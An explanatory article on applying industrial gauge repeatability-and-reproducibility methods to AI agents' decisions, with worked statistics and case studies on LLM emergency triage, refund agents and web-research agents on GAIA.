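# Measuring how repeatable AI agents' decisions are with industrial gauge methods

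## What it means for an agent's decision to repeat

An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads a case, calls software tools such as a search engine or an order database, and acts on what it finds. An agent given the same case twice may make two different decisions. Measuring instruments in factories have a similar problem, since a caliper may give slightly different readings of the same bolt. Quality engineers have developed experiments to estimate how much of the variation in readings comes from the instrument, how much from the people using it, and how much from real differences between bolts. Much of that method can be applied to agents by treating each decision as a reading.

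Suppose a shop sends the same refund request to its agent ten times. The customer wants to return a pair of headphones after opening the box, and the shop's policy accepts returns of "unused" goods. The agent approves the refund nine times and denies it once. The policy and the agent's instructions are also the same each time, so whether a real customer got the money back would depend on which attempt the shop acted on.

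In tests, agents given the same request more than once have often reached different outcomes. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) wrote return requests around unclear clauses in Amazon's return policy and gave 98 of them to each of four models three times. Two attempts by GPT-4.1 at the same request ended in the same outcome 69.5% of the time. The figure was 34.2% for GPT-5 and 28.6% for the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Consistency was hard to achieve because every request depended on a clause with more than one defensible reading, and there were seven possible outcomes, from a full refund to handing the case to a human. A second language model also played the customer and varied its messages between attempts, so some of the variation did not come from the agent.

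### Repeatability, reproducibility and accuracy

An *item* is one thing the agent must decide, here the refund request. A *run* is one complete attempt by the agent at one item. The *configuration* is the model, prompt, settings and tools used for a run. It includes the harness, the program that supplies the system prompt and tools and keeps the agent going from step to step. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) counts a change of harness as a change of prompt.

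*Repeatability* is how closely runs agree on the same item under the same configuration. *Reproducibility* is how closely decisions on the same item agree when the configuration changes, such as when someone rewords the prompt. Both terms come from the measurement of physical objects. Harkins (2025) explains in *Making Sense of Gage R&R Analysis* that, on a factory floor, repeatability concerns one operator measuring the same part repeatedly with one gauge, and reproducibility concerns different operators measuring it.

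The international vocabulary of measurement, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines a *repeatability condition of measurement*. It requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, and repeat measurements "over a short period of time". The time requirement is easy to overlook with software. For reproducibility, JCGM asks anyone reporting a figure to state which conditions changed and which did not, so a claim that an agent is "90% reproducible" means very little without those details.

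Repeatability is separate from *accuracy*, which JCGM calls *measurement accuracy* and defines as the closeness of a result to the true value. An agent that denies every refund request has perfect repeatability but is wrong on every valid request. Real models come close to this. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three language models picked out genes that met a statistical threshold. They typically returned the same list on every run, but some of those stable lists had no genes in common with the correct one. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes an agent that answered 94 questions repeatedly. On 21 of them, it gave the same answer in at least three fifths of its runs but was right in at most a fifth.

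Repeatability is still a partial guide to accuracy. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required looking up several documents. The models answered 82–87% of questions correctly when they used at most two different sequences of tool calls, compared with 41–65% when they used four or more. But every model was also consistently wrong on some questions, between 5.5% and 10% of the total. These made up 61% of the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent of the four. Taking a majority vote over three runs, which reduces random error but not systematic error, raised accuracy by at most two percentage points.

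### The disagreement rate

The simplest measure of repeatability is the *disagreement rate*, the probability that two runs on the same item give different decisions. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that a run ends in each of the possible decisions. Two independent runs both end in the first decision with probability p₁², both in the second with probability p₂², and so on. Whatever is left over is disagreement:

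D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

If an agent approves an item in 90% of runs and denies it in 10%, then D = 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. This means that 18% of pairs of runs give different answers, even though only 10% of runs end in denial.

With only ten runs, the direct way to estimate D is to count the pairs of runs that disagree. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and nine of those contain the single denial and an approval, so the estimate is 9/45, or 20%. Putting the observed shares into the formula gives 18%, which is slightly too low on average because the formula also compares each run with itself. The formula also assumes that runs do not influence each other. Mehta points out that this assumption fails when a tool has a memory, such as a shared database that earlier runs have altered.

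If only one decision is right, the agent's error rate is at least as high as its disagreement rate. In the refund example, the agent is wrong in at least 10% of runs, and in 90% if the refund should have been denied. An agent with a disagreement rate of zero could still be wrong in every run.

Some studies instead report how many items came out differently at least once, a number that grows with the number of runs even when the agent stays the same. The item with 90% approvals shows at least one split in 18% of experiments with two runs, 41% with five and 65% with ten. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for small open-weight models that place medical orders in a simulated hospital record system. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model set to low randomness, 11 of 21 items diverged at least once in five runs, while 33% of pairs of runs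 disagreed. Only the pairwise figure can be compared with results from studies that used a different number of runs.

The highest possible disagreement rate depends on the number of possible decisions. It is 50% for a two-way decision and about 86% for a seven-way decision, so GPT-5's 66% on the retail requests is not directly comparable with a figure from a yes/no task. The same average rate can also come from different patterns across items. A rate of 18% may mean that every item splits 90 to 10, or that 36% of items split 50 to 50 and the rest never vary. In the second case, a shop could send the requests that vary to a person.

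Counting disagreements requires a rule for when two decisions are the same, and Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the choice of rule changes the result considerably. With more randomness in its settings, the Llama model placed orders on 43 items. Across five runs, all 43 diverged if the rule counts any difference in the order or its destination, or a missing order. If only a different code, value, medication or dose counts, 28 diverged. The benchmark's own pass/fail grade changed on 21. The rule also has to cover runs that end with no decision. In *ARIA* (2026), an agent that tests car infotainment systems never contradicted an earlier verdict when it reached one, but some runs ended in an error. If a refund agent approves eight times and crashes twice, its disagreement rate is zero when the crashes are excluded and 32% when "no decision" counts as an outcome. The 32% figure seems to reflect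 the customer's experience better, because a crash leaves the customer waiting.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each candidate and draws one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely candidates. A long agent run involves thousands of these draws, and an early one can lead the agent to a different document or tool.

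At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token, which removes random sampling but not all variation. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) names floating-point effects (tiny rounding differences in the provider's computers) and changes in the provider's infrastructure as remaining causes. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

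An agent's tools and surroundings also add variation to its decisions. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), an agent built on Claude Fable 5 planned the analysis of a physics experiment 30 times from the same document. It retrieved different papers in different runs, which may partly explain why its plans differed.

The prompt's wording can also change an agent's decision. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave agents simulated series of investment returns and asked whether a forecasting model of their own would beat the historical average. Claude Opus 5.5 answered yes for 46% of the series under neutral instructions. On the same data, adding a sentence saying that earlier research had found a real signal raised this to 61%, while adding a sentence saying that success was very unlikely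 lowered it to 32%.

Finally, the provider may change the model it serves without changing the name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 hosted models over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might have expected to be more stable.

Random draws and rounding affect repeatability, while a reworded prompt affects reproducibility. A silent model update also affects reproducibility, although it looks like a repeatability problem because the user believes the configuration is the same. Quality engineers call the comparable fault in a gauge instability or drift, and it is why JCGM's definition specifies a "short period of time". Liu guarded against it by rerunning GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, which OpenAI offered only under undated names, with the old instructions while testing new ones.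 On series with no signal, Sol's rate of positive answers moved from 16% to 20% and Terra's from 44% to 41%, which were small shifts compared with the effects under study.

A check of this kind needs a *noise floor*, the variation that remains when nothing the user can control has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also asked the same version the same questions twice and got different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. A difference between versions no larger than that would not be evidence of an update.

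### Splitting the total variance

The disagreement rate shows how much runs differ on an item. It does not show whether that is a lot compared with the differences between items, or between prompts. For this, statisticians split the total variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into *variance components*, one for each source:

total variance = items + configurations + interaction + runs

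JMP (2026), from the makers of the statistics program JMP, gives the same sum for factory studies, with parts in place of items and operators in place of configurations.

| Component | In a factory | For a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Bolts really differ in length | Some requests deserve a refund more than others |
| Configurations | One operator reads high on every bolt | One prompt approves more of everything |
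| Interaction | One operator reads high on certain bolts only | One prompt is lenient about opened boxes and strict about late returns |
| Runs | The same operator gets a new number for the same bolt | The same prompt gives a new decision on the same request |

The interaction is the easiest of the four to miss. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) analyzes simulated ratings of language learners' responses, made with four prompts and three models. Within each of the twelve configurations, five runs agreed almost perfectly, with an agreement coefficient of .91 to .94, where 1 is perfect. The largest source of error, at 9.5% of the variance, was the interaction between responses and models, because the three models ranked the responses differently. Repeating runs with one model can't reveal this interaction, so a researcher who checked only the agreement between runs would have called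 every configuration reliable.

The split adds up in variances but not in their square roots, standard deviations. Suppose an agent's refunds have a standard deviation of $40 between requests and $30 between runs on the same request. The total standard deviation is $50, not $70, because a request with a high average refund is as likely to get a low run as a high one, so the two deviations partly cancel. If a and b are the two deviations, then (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. When the sources are independent, the last term averages out to zero, leaving a variance of 1,600 + 900 = 2,500. Quality Magazine's *Select the Right Gage R&R Calculation Method* (2005) compares this to a square room in a square building. A room whose wall is 10% as long as the building's takes up 1% of the floor. Industrial studies often report the ratio of standard deviations, which corresponds to wall length, so a measurement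 error of "10%" may account for only 1% of the variance.

For a yes/no decision scored as 1 or 0, the variance between runs on an item is p(1 − p), exactly half the disagreement rate. Liu's results allow a comparison of the two measures:

| Agent | Pairs of runs that disagree | Share of variance due to runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 20% | 46% |

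Sol's runs disagree only slightly more often than Opus's, but they account for 41% of the variance in its verdicts, compared with 26% for Opus. Much of this gap arises because Opus's verdicts varied more from one series to the next. Halving the disagreement rates gives run variances of about 0.06 for Opus and 0.075 for Sol. Dividing these by the shares gives total variances of roughly 0.23 and 0.18, which leaves about 0.17 for Opus and 0.11 for Sol from real differences between series. A share of variance always depends on the items in the study as well as on the agent, so the same agent will look worse on a set of very similar cases.

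### The agent as a gauge and as a process

An agent can be treated as either a factory gauge or a production process. A gauge should give the same reading each time it measures the same part, whereas a production process must make parts that fall within a limit.

We can treat the refund agent as a gauge that reads a request and reports "approve" or "deny". It is meant to detect differences between requests, and differences between runs on the same request are error. Gauge studies and agreement coefficients suit this view. We can also treat the agent as a process that issues refunds, where the shop may require each payment to be within $5 of the amount due. Every source of variation then counts, as does any constant error. Capability indices are suited to processes like this, and they compare the distance between a process's average and its limit with the spread of its results.

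An agent can get different verdicts when judged as a gauge and as a process. One that overpays every customer by exactly $8 is perfectly repeatable, so it is a flawless gauge but a useless process. Another agent's payments might vary within $2 of the right amount, which always meets the limit even though the payments never repeat exactly.

Liu's experiment provides data on the same agent both as a gauge and as a process that should raise few false alarms. As a gauge, Opus gave different verdicts on the same series in 12% of pairs. As a process, it reported a forecasting advantage in 34% of the 110 series that contained no signal, compared with 8% for a conventional statistical test. Adding a sentence that demanded evidence at the 5% significance level cut the false alarms to 3%, but it also cut the share of real signals detected at the strongest signal level from 74% to 45%. A study of repeatability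 alone would not have revealed the high rate of false alarms or the drop in detection.

Harkins writes that engineers check the gauge before they study the process, so that the study uses reliable data. The same order makes sense when one language model grades another's work, because if the grader's verdicts change from run to run, part of the spread in the agent's scores comes from the grader.

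## Emergency triage treated as a gauge study

Triage sorts patients by how urgently they need care. A triage nurse reads a few facts about a patient and assigns one of a small number of levels, much as an inspector reads a dimension off a part. In *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 as a measuring instrument. They gave it the same simulated patients repeatedly under differently worded prompts, and analyzed the answers with a gauge repeatability and reproducibility (gauge R&R) study, the standard factory test of such instruments.

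GPT-4 had no tools here and gave one short reply per run. This is the simplest kind of decision an agent can make, so it is a good example of how the gauge method works and where it fits badly.

### Parts, appraisers and repeats

A gauge study needs several people (the *appraisers* or operators) to each measure several parts several times. The design is *crossed* if every appraiser measures every part. Crossing makes comparisons fair because every appraiser's average covers the same parts, and every part's average covers the same appraisers. In an example from Statistics By Jim's *What is Gage R&R?*, three operators each measure the thickness of ten parts three times in random order, which gives 90 readings.

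The choice of parts affects the result. JMP advises engineers to sample parts across the full range the process produces and to pick operators at random. Quality Magazine warns against pulling ten parts straight off the production line, because they tend to be too alike.

The older way to analyze the readings is the *range method*, which engineers can do by hand:

1. For each appraiser and part, subtract the smallest reading from the largest. Average these ranges and divide by a constant, d₂. The result is the standard deviation for repeatability.
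2. Average all the readings of each appraiser. Divide the gap between the highest and lowest averages by a similar constant, then subtract a small correction for the run-to-run error that remains in the averages. The result is the standard deviation for reproducibility.
3. Average all the readings of each part, and divide the range of these averages by a third constant. The result is the standard deviation between parts.
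4. Combine the first two figures into the gauge's standard deviation, and add the parts to get the total:

gauge = √(repeatability² + reproducibility²)

total = √(gauge² + parts²)

The constants are needed because the range grows with the number of readings, even when the spread of the underlying values stays the same. The statistics company Minitab, in *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()*, defines d₂ as the average range, in standard deviations, of a sample from a normal distribution (a bell curve). It is 1.128 for two readings and 3.078 for ten, according to the table in Oregon State University's *Publications and Resources on Statistical Process Control (SPC)*.

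Statistical software usually offers a second calculation, the analysis of variance (ANOVA), which uses every reading instead of only the extremes. It starts from a *mean square* for each source: the sum of the squared deviations that belong to the source, divided by the number of independent comparisons behind it. The mean squares overlap. Part averages, for instance, differ partly because the parts differ and partly because averaging has not removed all the noise. ANOVA therefore subtracts the noise. With P parts, A appraisers and n repeats, OriginLab's *Algorithm for Gage R&R Study* gives these formulas for the variance components:

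runs = MS(runs)

interaction = (MS(interaction) − MS(runs)) / n

appraisers = (MS(appraisers) − MS(interaction)) / (P × n)

parts = (MS(parts) − MS(interaction)) / (A × n)

Reproducibility is the sum of the appraiser and interaction variance components. If the estimate of a component is negative, which can happen by chance, the software reports it as zero. The range method does not estimate the interaction.

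### The usual limits

The most common summary is %GRR, the gauge's standard deviation as a percentage of the total standard deviation. The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a trade association of carmakers and their suppliers, publishes the usual limits. A %GRR below 10% is acceptable, 10% to 30% may be acceptable depending on the use, and above 30% is unacceptable.

These limits apply to standard deviations. Minitab's *Is my measurement system acceptable?* gives the same limits for shares of variance as 1% and 9%. Mixing up the two scales can change the verdict. In the thickness example, the measuring system accounts for 10.67% of the variance. The square root of 0.1067 is 0.327, so the %GRR is 33% and the gauge fails. Comparing 10.67% with the 10% and 30% limits would wrongly rate the gauge as borderline.

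Another summary is the *number of distinct categories*, an estimate of how many groups of parts the gauge can tell apart:

categories = 1.41 × (standard deviation between parts) / (standard deviation of the gauge)

Minitab rounds the number of distinct categories down to a whole number, and AIAG asks for at least five. According to Minitab's *What is the number of distinct categories?*, a gauge with three categories can sort parts into low, middle and high, and one with fewer than two cannot tell parts apart. The number adds no information to the %GRR, since it equals 1.41 × √(1 − g²)/g, where g is the %GRR written as a fraction. Five categories therefore require a %GRR of about 27% or less. Minitab's *Gage This or Gage That?* (2014) notes that a gauge at 28% to 30% passes the %GRR test but fails the category test.

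In a worked example from SAS's *Average and Range Method*, a gauge's rating depends on what its variation is compared with. An inspector measures the thickness of gaskets, and the calculated variation is 0.235 for the gauge, 0.904 for the gaskets and 0.934 in total (all three multiplied by 5.15, which cancels out in the ratios). The %GRR is 25% and the number of categories is five, so the gauge just passes. But the specification allows gaskets to vary by only 0.4 mm, and the gauge's variation is 59% of that. The %GRR is low enough to pass only because the gaskets vary far more than they should.

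The limits themselves are conventions. SPC for Excel's *Acceptance Criteria for Measurement Systems Analysis (MSA)* finds no apparent rationale for 10% and 30%.

### GPT-4 and 391 disaster casualties

Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment (START) is a flowchart for sorting casualties at the scene of a disaster. It assigns red to people who need immediate treatment, yellow to those who can wait, green to those who can walk, and black ("expectant") to those rescuers do not expect to survive. Franc and colleagues chose it because it is simple, widely used and seemingly well suited to a computer.

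The study treated patients as the parts and prompts as the appraisers. Five disaster physicians wrote nine prompts without consulting each other. A script combined each prompt with each of 391 written patient descriptions, added an instruction to answer with only the color code, and sent each combination to GPT-4 ten times. This made 35,190 runs, all in September 2023 and at the default temperature, and 99.7% of them returned a valid color. To determine the correct answers, two specialists triaged every patient separately, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed on 88% of patients.

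Franc and colleagues attributed 14% of the variation to repeated runs of the same prompt, 4.2% to differences between prompts, and 81% to differences between patients. They also published how far the ten runs spread for each of the 3,519 combinations of prompt and patient, after numbering the colors from 1 (red) to 4 (black):

| Range of ten identical requests | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
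| 0 (same color every time) | 1,735 | 49.3% |
| 1 | 1,459 | 41.5% |
| 2 | 226 | 6.4% |
| 3 | 99 | 2.8% |

GPT-4 chose the same color every time in fewer than half of the combinations. In the 99 combinations at the bottom of the table, ten identical requests produced both red (top priority) and black (beyond help) for the same casualty. Only 27 of the 391 patients received the same color in all valid runs across the nine prompts.

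The table also limits the disagreement rate to between 10% and 30% of all pairs. The rate would be 10% if only one run differed from the rest in every mixed set, and 30% if every set were as evenly split as its range allows.

GPT-4 gave the correct color in 63.9% of runs. It rated patients as too urgent in 32.9% and not urgent enough in 3.1%. Franc and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis in which people using START were right 73% of the time, rated 14% of patients as too urgent, and rated 10% as not urgent enough. GPT-4 therefore made more mistakes than people did, but fewer of the kind that delays treatment.

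Accuracy ranged from 46.7% to 72.0% across the nine prompts. Prompt 8 gave the most consistent answers, with an average range of 0.36, but its accuracy of 54.4% was the second lowest. Prompt 4 was both the least consistent, with an average range of 1.27, and the least accurate, at 46.7%.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Repeatability, reproducibility, and diagnostic accuracy of a commercial large language model (ChatGPT)* (Franc, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), used the same method on the five-level triage scale used in Canadian emergency departments. It combined 61 patient descriptions with six prompts and ran each combination 30 times, for 10,980 runs. Repeated runs accounted for 21% of the variation and prompts for 4%. Accuracy was 47.5%, with 38.7% of answers too urgent and 13.7% not urgent enough. Longer and more detailed prompts made the answers more reproducible but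 barely more accurate. The disaster paper cites this study as finding 14% for repeated runs, 4.1% for prompts and 61.4% for accuracy, which does not match the study's own abstract.

### Recalculating the results

Franc and colleagues quote the limits of 10% and 30%, but they do not report a %GRR comparable with them, because their percentages are shares of variance. These percentages add up to about 100, which percentages based on standard deviations would not. The ratios also show this. The standard deviations are 0.17 for repeatability and 0.091 for reproducibility, a ratio of 1.9. The corresponding percentages, 14% and 4.2%, have a ratio of 3.3, close to the square of 1.9.

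Runs and prompts together therefore account for about 18% of the variance. The square root of 0.18 gives a %GRR near 43%, well above the 30% limit. A reader who compared the 18% directly with the limits would have put GPT-4 in the middle band, which Franc and colleagues describe as adequate for low-risk situations. The same conversion for the emergency-department study, assuming that its percentages are also shares of variance, gives a %GRR of 50%:

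| | Disaster study | Emergency-department study |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from runs | 14% | 21% |
| Variance from prompts | 4.2% | 4% |
| %GRR | 43% | 50% |
| Distinct categories | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Levels on the scale | 4 | 5 |

By this calculation, GPT-4 could separate disaster casualties into about three groups on a four-level scale. This figure is so close to three that rounding in the published percentages determines whether Minitab's rule gives three or two. The earlier study's figure becomes two, so the model could do little more than tell urgent patients from less urgent ones.

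The disaster paper reports an overall gauge R&R of "0.19%". This is almost certainly a standard deviation in triage levels with a stray percent sign, because √(0.17² + 0.091²) is 0.19. If the figure really were a percentage, GPT-4 would be an extraordinarily precise instrument.

The paper's repeatability standard deviation of 0.17 also does not match the ranges in the table above. They average 0.63, and dividing by 3.078, the constant for ten readings, gives 0.20. Getting 0.17 would require a divisor of about 3.7. If 0.20 is right and the other components stay the same, runs and prompts account for 23% of the variance and the %GRR rises to 48%, which does not change the verdict.

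A more serious problem is that the range measures spread poorly when the data have only four possible values. Ten runs that split nine to one and ten that split five to five both have a range of 1, but their variances are 0.10 and 0.28. The method also averages the ranges before squaring, which understates the variation when half of the sets have none and the other half have a lot. The published table implies an average variance between runs of at least 0.07, even if every mixed set was as lopsided as its range allows. A standard deviation of 0.17 corresponds to a variance of only 0.03.

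The variation between patients also seems too small. The published figures imply that all the codes together had a standard deviation of about 0.45 levels. But the paper also reports how often GPT-4 was right, too urgent or not urgent enough for each color, and those percentages require a standard deviation of at least 0.84. The likely cause is the third step of the range method, which divides the range of the patient averages by about 5.9, the average range in standard deviations for 391 values from a normal distribution. Patient averages on a scale from 1 to 4 can differ by at most three levels, so the method cannot return a figure above 3/5.9, or 0.51.

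Both figures are too small, so the errors partly cancel in the ratio. Based on the published tables alone, the true share of variance from runs must lie between roughly 7% and 36%. The reported 14% is within that range, most of which is above the 9% limit, so GPT-4 probably did fail as a gauge. An ANOVA of the individual codes would settle whether it did.

### How well the method suits color codes

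Franc and colleagues gave several reasons for choosing a gauge study. Industry has long used the method and documented it well, which makes it easy for others to repeat. It separates variation in the tool from variation among the people (or prompts) using it. It also needs no correct answers, which is important in medicine, where experts often disagree.

The range method's divisor, d₂, comes from the normal distribution, so their remaining reason for using the method does not hold. They argued that it suits triage levels, which are *ordinal* (ordered, but with no fixed distances between them), because it does not assume normality or linearity. Standard ANOVA also assumes normality. SAS's *Gauge Repeatability and Reproducibility Analysis* models the parts, operators and errors as independent normal variables. However, ANOVA's estimates of the components are still correct on average when the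 data are not normal, which makes it the better choice here, although its significance tests are less trustworthy.

Subtracting one color code from another also assumes that the levels are equally far apart. A switch from red to yellow counts the same as one from yellow to green, although the first mistake may be fatal and the second usually is not. The study put black after green because rescuers attend to people in that order, so a switch between red and black counts as three steps. If the colors were ordered by severity, black would be next to red and the same switch would count as one step. The 99 combinations with a range of 3 would then look much less alarming, even though GPT-4's decisions would be the same. Disagreement rates avoid this problem but treat all disagreements as equally bad. For subjective ratings, Jim Frost of Statistics By Jim recommends attribute agreement analysis,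 which uses kappa-type coefficients.

The calculation also assumes that repeats are independent. Each of GPT-4's replies came from a separate request, so an earlier answer could not directly influence a later one. The order of the requests is a bigger concern, because the script ran all the patients through one prompt, with ten repeats in a row for each, before moving on to the next prompt. If OpenAI had changed the model partway through, the effect would have appeared as a difference between prompts. Factory studies randomize the order of measurement to prevent this.

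The 4% for prompts needs particular caution. Franc and colleagues describe a calculation based on the range of all runs for each patient, but those ranges average 1.5 levels and would give a standard deviation of about 0.3. Their figure of 0.091 better fits the usual formula, which compares only the overall average of each prompt, and it corresponds to a gap of about 0.3 levels between the highest and lowest averages. Two prompts with the same average can still assign different colors to many patients. The range method leaves out this interaction, and the gap of 25 percentage points in accuracy between the best and worst prompts suggests that it may have been large. Franc and colleagues warn that nine prompts, written by whichever physicians were available, cannot support firm conclusions about the effect of wording.

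The %GRR also depends on the mix of patients. More than half of the 391 were green and only 25 were black. If the variance between patients had been half as large and GPT-4 had been just as inconsistent, the %GRR would have been 55% instead of 43%. A hospital that wants to know how a model would behave on its own patients has to test it on a similar mix.

The choice of limits matters just as much. Minitab presents the AIAG limits alongside a more lenient scheme by the statistician Donald Wheeler, which grades a gauge by its intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from real differences between items. Wheeler's top class begins at 80%, so the disaster study, with about 82%, would be first class under his scheme but unacceptable under AIAG's. Wheeler's scheme is based on whether a factory using the gauge would notice a large shift in the average of its process, which is possible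 even with a noisy gauge if there are many readings. Because a casualty gets only one reading, AIAG's stricter limits come closer to what triage needs, though a limit on the number of emergencies missed in any run would be more useful than either.

### Triage tests in 2026

The GPT-4 results from Franc and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced the one they tested. Several groups have since asked newer models triage questions repeatedly. None ran a full gauge study with crossed prompts and a split of the variance, so only the run-to-run variation can be compared.

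The largest of these tests, reported in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), gave 16 models the records of 16,107 real adult patients who had walked into a German emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. Repeating the test showed "substantial variability in 23% of cases". With two runs per case, the disagreement rate between runs would be 23%, but with ten runs it could be as low as 5%. The models' agreement with the nurses' triage levels, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. A model reached the top of that range only when the prompt led it through the decision step by step. Franc and colleagues had instead told GPT-4 to answer with only a color, so it could not work through the flowchart in writing.

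Two tests with written cases found higher repeatability. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used 112 psychiatric cases and four levels of urgency. They sent each message three times to 13 of the 15 chatbots at a low temperature of 0.2. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. They submitted 50 urology cases three times each, in random order, through the ordinary web interfaces with default settings. Two urologists sorted the replies into three levels.

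| | Runs per case | All runs identical | Pairs of runs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franc and colleagues, GPT-4 | 10 | 49% | 10–30% |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues, 13 chatbots | 3 | 91% | about 6% |
| Cai and colleagues, six chatbots | 3 | 78–96% | about 3–15% |

Only the last column can be compared across studies, because the number of runs differs. Its values for the two newer studies were calculated assuming that every split was two against one. The newer models appear more repeatable than GPT-4, but progress is not the only reason. The cases also differed, the urology scale had only three levels, and the psychiatric test used a lower temperature than GPT-4's default.

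Weilnhammer and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of 0.971 between runs. Differences between runs therefore account for about 3% of the variance, which gives a %GRR of 17%, in AIAG's middle band. The formula for distinct categories gives eight, twice the number of levels on the scale, so the result cannot be a literal count of groups when the readings are codes. The calculation also makes the chatbots look slightly better than they should, because it counts lasting differences between chatbots as real variation, along with differences between patients.

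Cai and colleagues also measured the share of emergencies in which at least one of the three runs failed to recommend emergency care, a measure closer to what matters for a patient. It was zero for four of the chatbots, one case in 25 for Kimi 3.0 and three in 25 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude missed five of its 75 emergency runs. Those misses were spread over three patients, so at least two of them would have been sent to the emergency department in some runs and not in others. An average over all cases would hide this inconsistency, since Claude still recognized 93% of emergencies.

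Higher repeatability has not meant higher accuracy. The psychiatric chatbots were unanimous 91% of the time, but their accuracy was only 42% to 72%, and taking the majority of three runs raised the average by about one percentage point. Shyr and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models*, likewise found that neither repeatability nor reproducibility correlated with diagnostic accuracy. They define both terms much as a gauge study does but apply them to the text of the answers. For each, they measure how similar the answers are in meaning and how stable the model's token probabilities are while it writes. Answers varied less on real cases of rare disease than on questions from the United States medical licensing exam, which is surprising because the exam questions are more clear-cut. Shyr and colleagues suggest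 that the complexity of real cases may narrow the range of answers. Their measures suit medical explanations, where the reasoning matters, better than triage, where two differently worded replies can send a patient to the same place.

In 97% of the errors in the psychiatric test, the chatbot rated a patient as too urgent. A factory would recalibrate a gauge that consistently read high, and Weilnhammer and colleagues did much the same with the chatbots. They worked out a fixed rule for translating each chatbot's urgency levels, such as reading "within 48 hours" as "within a week", and then applied it to newly written messages about the same 112 cases. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 68%, and no chatbot missed more emergencies than before. This kind of correction only works on errors that repeat. Whether it would work for new patients remains open, because the test didn't include any.

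## Web-research agents run 64 times per question

The triage models each gave a short reply without using any tools. A web-research agent searches, chooses which pages to open and combines what it finds, so its runs can diverge at many more points. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times on each question to measure how much this matters.

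The study used two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA's validation set has 165 questions, all with short, unambiguous answers. Level 1 questions need at most five steps and one tool, while Level 3 questions may need any number of either. FRAMES has 824 questions that require facts from several documents, and the study used a random sample of 50. Another model, o4-mini, marked each answer right or wrong against the correct one. Runs that crashed or took longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong, so some of the variation may come from slow servers.

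Two OpenAI models, both since superseded, differed most on the 26 Level 3 questions. With web search, GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly and GPT-5 answered 44.2%. The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance that comes from real differences between questions, was 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5. Mustahsan and colleagues concluded that GPT-5 was more consistent as well as more accurate. The published figures do not support the claim about consistency, because an agent can have a low ICC without being erratic.

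### The ICC of pass/fail results

The study used the *one-way* ICC, which splits the variance between items and runs only:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between runs)

In *Intraclass Correlations*, Shrout and Fleiss (1979) distinguish the reliability of a single rating from that of an average of several. Mustahsan and colleagues chose the single-rating version, which suits a user who asks each question once. In a reply to readers of *Problems With Gauge R&R Studies*, Wheeler (2011) describes the same quantity as the correlation between two measurements of one item.

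For pass/fail results, the ICC depends only on each item's success rate, p. Let m be the average of p over all items.

1. The variance between items is Var(p).
2. The variance between runs on one item is p(1 − p). Its average over all items is m(1 − m) − Var(p).
3. Adding the two gives a total of m(1 − m), so

ICC = Var(p) / [m(1 − m)]

Consider two agents that both answer half of a test correctly:

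| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the easier half of the questions | 90% | 70% |
| Success rate on the harder half | 10% | 30% |
| Accuracy, m | 50% | 50% |
| Var(p) | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| ICC | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Pairs of runs that disagree | 18% | 42% |

Agent A nearly always passes or nearly always fails a given question, so one run says a lot about the next. Agent B's results are much harder to predict. The disagreement rate follows from the other figures:

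D = 2m(1 − m) × (1 − ICC)

The first part, 2m(1 − m), is how often two runs would differ if they came from questions picked at random. When two agents are equally accurate, the one with the higher ICC must therefore have the lower disagreement rate. This no longer holds when their accuracies differ, as they do on GAIA. The last column of the next table is twice the variance between runs, calculated from the published variances and ICCs:

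| GAIA level | Agent | Accuracy | ICC | Pairs of runs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |
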